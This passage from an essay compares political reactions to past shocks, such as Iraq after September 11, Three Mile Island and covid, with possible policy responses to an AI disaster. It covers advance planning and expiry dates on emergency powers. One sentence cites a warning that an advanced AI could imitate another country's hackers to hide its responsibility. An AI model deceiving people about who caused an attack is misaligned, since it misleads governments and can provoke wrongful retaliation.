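
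The history supports much of this, since the wish to remove Saddam predated the attacks but led to war only after them. But politicians of both parties shared that wish by then, which suggests that a shock does most to advance a policy that already has wide support. Leffler's account also gives Bush a larger role than an explanation based on factions does.

The invasion wasn't a panicked reaction either. It came 18 months after September 11, plenty of time for the kind of review that Stern and Wiener recommend. Delay doesn't prevent an overreaction if nobody uses the time to question the plan.

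Other shocks turned out differently. Shlegeris notes that covid did not make governments much more afraid of larger biological threats. Three Mile Island may be a closer parallel to an AI accident, because the reaction far exceeded the harm. The Cuban missile crisis led to a sensible measure, a hotline between Washington and Moscow.

A shock can also help people who want fewer restrictions. DeepSeek's success with relatively little computing power seems to have helped those who wanted looser controls on chip exports, because it made the existing controls look useless. One reader of Shlegeris's comparison pointed out that the same success could have been an argument for tighter controls. After an AI disaster, a government might restrict its own companies, or it might blame China and tell those companies to go faster.

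Other readers replied that people should prepare good plans now, so that officials don't have to improvise or adopt whatever the loudest faction offers. One suggested that the plans should come from somewhere prestigious, but that may not be enough. Before the invasion of Iraq, the State Department ran a large planning effort, the Future of Iraq Project, which the Pentagon officials in charge of the occupation mostly ignored.

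A plan made in advance can also be used for the wrong emergency. The people who wanted to remove Saddam had their policy ready years before September 11, which was part of the problem. A useful plan for an AI disaster would have to specify which events it covers and what officials must find out before using it. They would usually need to know who or what was responsible, but Wildeford and Delaney warn that an advanced AI could imitate another country's hackers. Karl Mueller thinks better tools for tracing attacks are worth having under any strategy.

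Putting an expiry date on emergency measures would also help. Shlegeris was puzzled that John Kerry, who ran against Bush in 2004, didn't attack him harder over the missing weapons, and thought this was probably because Kerry had voted to authorise the war. Legislators who approve sweeping AI powers in the weeks after a disaster may be just as slow to admit a mistake, and an expiry date would at least force them to vote again.
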